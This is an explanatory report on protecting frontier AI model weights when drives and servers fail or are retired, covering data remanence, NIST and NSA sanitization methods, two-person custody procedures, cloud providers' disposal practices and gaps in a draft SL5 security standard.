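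In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether encrypted long-distance connections could withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, the company might not need the drives; otherwise, the rule on physical media would greatly restrict or prevent training across several sites. They ask for security analysis of the connections and for ways to train with drives in case the rule stands.

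If a company could compress the updates a thousandfold, each set would be 2.1 gigabytes and would take less than five hours to send across the boundary at 1 megabit per second. But a thief who already had an old copy of the weights could use stolen updates to keep it current. The updates therefore need the same protection as the weights, whether they travel by drive or by network.

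## Replacing and retiring drives and servers that have held model weights

A company can limit how often it sends weights between sites, but it can't stop its drives from failing. Somebody has to take each failed drive out of its server, and the drive may still hold a copy of the weights. When the company replaces its servers a few years later, it has the same problem with every drive at once.

### What a server retains without power

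Data remanence is data that stays on a device after someone deletes it or turns off the power. An AI server has at least six places to check:

| Part | What it may hold | How long it lasts without power |
|---|---|---|
| Local drives | Full or partial copies of the weights | Years on hard drives, months to years on solid-state drives |
| Boot drive | Operating system, logs and passwords, plus pieces of the weights if the server saved its memory after a crash | The same |
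| Main memory | Weights on their way to the accelerators, and encryption keys | Seconds at room temperature, longer if someone cools it |
| Accelerator memory | The weights in use | Probably also seconds |
| Management controller | Passwords, logs and firmware | Years |
| Network card | Firmware and settings, and sometimes a small drive of its own | Years |

Solid-state drives store data as trapped electric charge, which slowly leaks away. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, requires a data-center drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for at least three months without power at 40°C. A lightly used drive can keep its data much longer, so leaving a drive on a shelf doesn't reliably erase it.

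Main memory loses its contents gradually after the power is cut. In 2008 Princeton researchers led by J. Alex Halderman cooled memory chips to about −50°C with upside-down cans of air duster. After ten minutes without power, less than 1% of the bits had decayed. Newer memory may behave differently, but an hour without power at room temperature should be more than enough for the contents to decay. Staff can log the shutdown time and leave the server in its rack for that hour.

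Accelerator memory holds the weights for as long as the server is running the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights are unencrypted there even on Nvidia chips with confidential computing, which controls who can read the memory but doesn't encrypt it. This memory is similar to main memory, so it should also lose its contents soon after a shutdown. But the type in current accelerators didn't exist in 2008, so the Princeton times don't apply to it directly.

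Magneto-resistive memory works much like ordinary memory but keeps its data without power, according to NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026). A parts list that only says "memory" therefore isn't enough to decide what to do with a part.

The management controller is a small computer that lets staff control a server remotely, even when the server is switched off. It has far too little storage for a large model, but it can hold passwords that still work elsewhere, and an attacker could hide an implant in its firmware. Some advanced network cards run their own operating system and have at least 64 gigabytes of storage, enough for about 3% of the 2.1-terabyte model in the earlier example. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, current federal guidelines count memory chips and networking devices as storage media, so a checklist that covers only drives is incomplete.

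### Clearing, purging and destroying

Sanitization means treating a storage device so that recovering its data is infeasible for a given level of effort. The current US guidance is NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced an edition from 2014. It has three methods, which BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?* summarizes:

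- Clear: overwrite all the storage that a user can reach. This is generally for devices that stay within the organization.
- Purge: make recovery infeasible even with advanced laboratory techniques. This is for devices that leave the organization, and some purging techniques leave the device usable.
- Destroy: make recovery infeasible and leave the device unable to store data.

Clearing can miss data because drives have storage that users can't reach. Solid-state drives have spare capacity and move data around to spread wear, and both solid-state and hard drives stop using faulty areas without erasing them. Pieces of the weights can remain in any of these places.

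Cryptographic erase purges a drive by destroying the key to its encrypted data instead of the data itself. It is by far the fastest way to purge a drive, taking only moments, whereas overwriting a 30-terabyte hard drive at 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours. Cryptographic erase only works if the drive never held unencrypted weights and nobody has another copy of the key.

NIST (2025) kept and expanded its advice on cryptographic erase in the new edition. For every other technique, it now refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard), NSA's specifications, or another standard their organization has approved. It also clarifies when an organization can rely on keys it manages outside the drive. This is useful for model weights because the company can destroy an outside key without relying on the drive.

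NSA has stricter rules for its own staff and contractors. They must sanitize a device, have someone formally review and declassify the remains, and only then release them for recycling. For an ordinary hard drive they have three main options:

- Degauss it, which means erasing it with a strong magnetic field, and then bend the platters inside.
- Grind it up in an approved machine.
- Burn it at more than 670°C.

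None of these methods is a software command. A company can wipe and reuse a drive under NIST guidance, but following NSA guidance leaves the drive unusable.

NSA warns that some hard drives and solid-state drives look identical at first glance, but a degausser has no effect on a solid-state drive's data. Some hard drives also contain flash memory on their circuit board, which users have to treat separately unless they destroy the whole drive. NSA asks users to check the manufacturer and model number, but it also requires them to remove labels before sanitizing a drive. They therefore have to identify the drive and log its serial number before removing the labels, because afterward nothing on the outside connects the drive to the custody log.

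Some of the newest and largest hard drives use a laser to heat the disk as they write. In the manual, NSA currently approves only burning for destroying these drives, although its separate lists of approved equipment can add other methods. Few data centers have a furnace, so a company that wants to meet NSA's rules without sending intact drives off site should check how it will destroy a type of drive before buying thousands of them.

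Small fragments of a drive can still contain a lot of data. At one terabit per square inch, roughly the density of a modern hard drive, a piece of platter two millimeters square could hold almost 0.8 gigabytes. Someone would need a specialist laboratory to read the data, if that is possible at all. NSA recommends destroying devices in bulk and mixing the debris, which makes it harder to find the pieces of any one drive.

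### Why a failed drive is the hard case

Staff can send a working drive an erase command and then read the drive to check the result, but a failed drive may not respond to the command even if most of it is intact. If a solid-state drive's controller fails, the memory chips can still hold all their data, and a laboratory can remove the chips and read them directly. If a hard drive's motor fails, a data recovery company can move the platters into a working drive to read them.

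A partly working drive can be more misleading than a dead one because it may report that it has erased itself when it hasn't. Even healthy drives can do this. In 2011 Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the erase commands built into a dozen solid-state drives. The commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them properly, but one drive reported success and left all its data intact. Blancco, another seller of erasure software, says the new NIST edition separates verification from validation. Verification confirms that the erase operation finished, so Wei's drive would have passed it, while validation confirms that the data is gone.

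Many self-encrypting drives store their encryption key inside the drive. If such a drive fails, the company can't make it erase the key, and a laboratory might be able to repair the drive and unlock it. If the server encrypts the weights before writing them, the key is stored outside the drive, and the company can destroy it while the dead drive is still in its slot. Each drive needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would also make the healthy drives unreadable.

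This is enough if a company trusts its key management completely. Otherwise, the company should still destroy the drive, for the same reason it uses couriers for encrypted drives.

### Following one failed drive

When a solid-state drive in a weight enclave stops responding, the monitoring software opens a repair ticket with the drive's serial number and slot. Technicians should not open these tickets themselves, because a corrupt technician might report a healthy drive as failed and have a readable copy of the weights removed from the server with the correct paperwork.

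Once the other drives have taken over the drive's work, the key custodians destroy its key. At 10 a.m., two people with the highest clearance in the draft SL5 Standard enter the room, escorting a technician from the manufacturer if they need one. The draft bans cameras and wireless devices in the room, so their barcode scanner must be wired.

One person pulls out the drive. The other scans the label and compares the serial number with the ticket before the drive goes anywhere. It is easy to pull the neighboring drive by mistake, which would remove a second set of data and might stop the server. Some drives have several numbers, as Morgan Stanley found, so the two people also check that they are reading the right one.

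The label needs this much attention because staff can't read a dead drive's serial number electronically. Someone could move the label to another dead drive, send that one to the shredder and keep the original. The numbers would match at every later step. The best time to prevent this is while the drive is being moved from its slot to the sealed bag, when both people can see it.

Staff seal the drive in a numbered bag, record the number and put the bag through the slot of a steel bin. The bin stays inside the protected room and has two locks, with a different person holding each key. Staff regularly count the bags without opening them.

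On Friday two people take the bin to a shredder elsewhere in the building. One of them should be someone who doesn't remove drives, because a pair that handles every step could hide a missing drive more easily. They compare the bags with the log, then open one bag at a time and scan the drive at the shredder's opening. They remove the label, put the drive in, and both watch until the fragments come out.

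The two witnesses sign a record for each drive. Blancco says a sanitization certificate should include the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, along with the sanitization method and technique. The record should also include the witnesses' names and the bag number.

That afternoon, someone who handled none of the drives compares the tickets, the removal log and the destruction records. A ticket with no destruction record means the drive is still in the bin or somebody took it. A destruction record with no ticket probably means somebody pulled the wrong drive. The replacement drive also needs its own entry, or the next inventory will find a drive with no record.

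### About two drives a day

A company with 10,000 servers and eight drives in each has 80,000 drives. If 1% of them fail each year, that is 800 drives, or about two a day.

Real failure rates are close to this. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes statistics on the drives in its own data centers:

| Failure rate used | Annual rate | Failed drives per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 1% | 800 | 2.2 |
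| Backblaze's hard drives in 2024 | 1.57% | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| Backblaze's solid-state boot drives in 2022 | 0.98% | 784 | 2.1 |

AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, but these drives handle heavier workloads than boot drives do, so the true figure could be higher than the one in the last row.

At this rate, requiring a second person adds very little work. If each removal takes two people half an hour, 800 removals take 800 person-hours a year, which is less than half of one full-time job. The company could save time by collecting failed drives once a week, though each drive would then stay in its slot longer.

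If the company replaces its drives every five years, planned retirement removes an average of 16,000 a year, 20 times as many as fail. These drives arrive in large batches, when a whole hall of servers is retired at once and people are scanning hundreds of labels a day. If one record in 1,000 is wrong (an invented rate), the company will have about 17 discrepancies a year, and each will look like a missing drive until someone explains it.

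Accelerators break down more often than drives. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, and over 54 days faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72. At that rate, a cluster of 80,000 would have about 7,300 interruptions a year, or 20 a day. Many of these probably need only a restart, so many fewer accelerators would leave the building. But a company that plans its repair visits around two failed drives a day will underestimate how often people open its servers.

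### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish

Many AI developers rent at least some of their servers. Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as companies that give up physical control of the hardware running their models. The cloud provider decides what happens to a failed drive in a rented server.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all describe their disposal practices in public documents for customers:

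| Company | Drives it can erase | Drives it can't erase | Is a second check documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Erases them in several steps, logs the result by serial number and reuses them | Stores them securely until it can destroy them | Yes, at least two independent "validators" confirm the erasure |
| Microsoft | Wipes them in line with NIST SP 800-88 | Shreds, pulverizes, disintegrates or burns them, and keeps records | Not in its general description |
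| Amazon | Sanitizes them with techniques from NIST SP 800-88 | Keeps them under its control until it has securely decommissioned them | Not in its general description |

Google makes the clearest commitment in its data processing terms, where it promises two validators for the erasure of a drive, but it doesn't specify whether a validator has to be a person. For a drive that it can't erase, which is the harder case, Google promises secure storage and destruction but doesn't mention a second check.

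Microsoft and Amazon may well use two people in practice. Their auditors' reports, which customers can request, are more detailed than their web pages. A customer could ask for the disposal procedure itself and check whether it requires a witness and what the witness has to look at.

A developer that keeps weights on rented servers can't watch the provider retire the hardware, even if the provider has a good procedure. The developer should therefore encrypt the weights with keys that it controls and destroy those keys when it stops renting the servers. This protects the weights on the drives but not in the accelerators' memory, so the developer also needs the provider to confirm that it has cut the power before anyone removes an accelerator.

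### Parts that the supplier wants back

When a drive fails under warranty, the manufacturer normally sends a replacement and expects the old one back. The failed drive then goes by ordinary freight to a repair center, perhaps in another country, and the manufacturer may repair it and send it to someone else. A company that returns drives from a weight enclave this way has no control over them once they leave its loading dock.

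For an extra charge, server makers let customers keep a failed drive and still get a replacement. Dell calls this service Keep Your Hard Drive, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls it Defective Media Retention. Both companies also offer versions that cover other parts. The best time to buy this coverage is with the servers, before a technician comes to collect a failed part.

Accelerators are harder to keep because they are expensive. If the company replaces 800 a year at $30,000 each, losing the warranty credit would cost $24 million a year. The manufacturer also needs the faulty chips back to find out why they failed. Returning an accelerator after a logged hour without power seems reasonable for most companies, provided they have checked the board for other chips that retain data.

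The company should also remove the accelerator from its list of approved devices. Otherwise someone who stole and repaired it could still use it to pass attestation and request keys to the weights.

An accelerator that returns after three weeks at a repair center needs the same checks on arrival as a new one, because as many people have handled it. NIST's explanation of the inspection control SR-10, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, applies the control to components that have left the areas an organization controls. A refurbished replacement needs the same checks because it has had a previous owner.

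In a leased building, the company usually owns its servers and can bring in its own shredder, but the landlord's technicians may offer to swap a drive to save a trip. The contract with the landlord should forbid this unless two of the company's own people are present. If the servers are leased, the leasing company owns the drives, so the lease should let the customer keep or destroy them for a set price.

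Resale adds companies to the chain of custody. Data Center Frontier's *AI Compresses the Data Center Hardware Lifecycle*, an article that promotes a disposal company, recommends reducing handoffs, finding out who the downstream buyers are, and requiring certification such as NAID AAA, whose auditors make unannounced visits. This advice is sensible, but the Morgan Stanley case shows that it helps little if the contractor quietly picks a different buyer.

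### Destroying everything or reusing it

The case for destroying drives is that two witnesses can watch a drive go into a shredder without having to trust the manufacturer's firmware, the erasure software or the company's key management. Destruction also works on dead drives, and it means a tired employee doesn't have to decide thousands of times whether a drive is safe to sell.

Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* argues against mandatory destruction, which it describes as a response to studies in which standard erase commands gave inconsistent results. If staff can now verify that a drive is blank, they have less reason to shred it. Cigent sells erasure products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for drives that respond properly.

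Reuse also saves money and materials. If 16,000 retired drives a year would sell for $500 each (again an invented figure), shredding them forgoes $8 million a year in sales. Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024, although that figure includes equipment it broke up for materials.

Erasing drives also has a security advantage. Staff can erase a working drive while it is still in the server, so it never sits in a bin or on a truck with readable weights on it. If a company relies only on shredding, readable drives collect in a bin until they are shredded.

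For drives that have held the weights of a frontier model, the best choice is to destroy the key or erase the drive in its slot, then shred it. Each step protects the weights if the other fails, and $8 million a year is small compared with the cost of training the model. Staff can reuse the rest of the server after removing the drives, resetting the management controller and network cards, and replacing their firmware with clean copies. The company can follow the ordinary NIST rules for drives that never held weights, if its records are good enough to identify them.

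### What the standards require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers the transport of storage media outside controlled areas in MP-5. The organization has to protect the media, stay accountable for them, document the trip and let only authorized people take part. An optional addition, MP-5(3), requires only one named custodian.

MP-6 requires an organization to sanitize media before they leave its control or are reused, using a technique strong enough for the data's sensitivity. MP-6(1) adds that the organization must review, approve, track, document and verify each disposal. MP-6(2) requires it to test its sanitization equipment. NSA requires users to test a degausser before every session because heat, impact or wear can weaken it.

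The two-person rule is in another optional addition, MP-6(7), called dual authorization. In its explanation, NIST calls for two technically qualified people to carry out the sanitization, partly to guard against false claims that it was done. This is much closer to two-person integrity than NIST's general control on dual authorization, which requires only two approvals. However, MP-6(7) isn't in NIST's standard set of controls for high-impact systems, so a company has to choose to add it.

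The draft SL5 Standard's two-person rule for protected rooms covers pulling a drive out of a server, but the draft has no controls from the media protection or maintenance families, and it omits SR-12, the control on disposing of components. Someone following only the draft would have two people watch the drive until it left the room, but would have no rule for putting it in a bin, shredding it or returning it under warranty.

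The gap is deliberate because the draft is partial. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version of SL5 on Impact Level 6 (IL6), a US military standard for cloud computing. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 combines several existing sets of controls and applies to cloud providers that handle information classified as Secret. The full version should therefore inherit rules on disposal. Whether those rules require a second person depends on the existing sets and on what the task force adds, and rules written for Secret information may be too weak against SL5's adversary. Adding MP-6(7) would be an easy improvement because it needs no new technology and little extra labor.

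AI developers have published more about protecting weights in use than about handling drives that have held them. Anthropic has described two-person authorization for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth, and OpenAI has described requiring several approvals for sensitive resources. These measures control access to running systems and don't protect the weights on a drive once someone has removed it.

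Another approach is to build servers that people rarely need to open. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to run finished models at SL5. They would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and RAND thinks companies could build them now with proven technology. RAND says these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's summary of the report doesn't mention repairs or disposal, but restricting access means fewer people can replace parts, and fixed software gives staff fewer reasons to visit.

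Tamper-proof modules for storing weights could also help. If weights were readable only inside such a module, the rest of the server would be much less sensitive, and staff could concentrate on tracking and destroying the modules. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked such a module eighth in importance among AI security needs.

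A simpler option is to leave failed drives where they are. Microsoft ran more than 850 servers without repairs for two years in a sealed data center on the seabed off Scotland, and reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. If drives fail at Backblaze's annual rate of 1.57%, a server with eight drives has about a 92% chance of losing no more than one in four years. A company that included one spare drive in each server could therefore leave most servers alone until it retired them, then destroy all the drives in one supervised operation. Staff would still have to enter the room when accelerators failed, but they could leave the drives in place.
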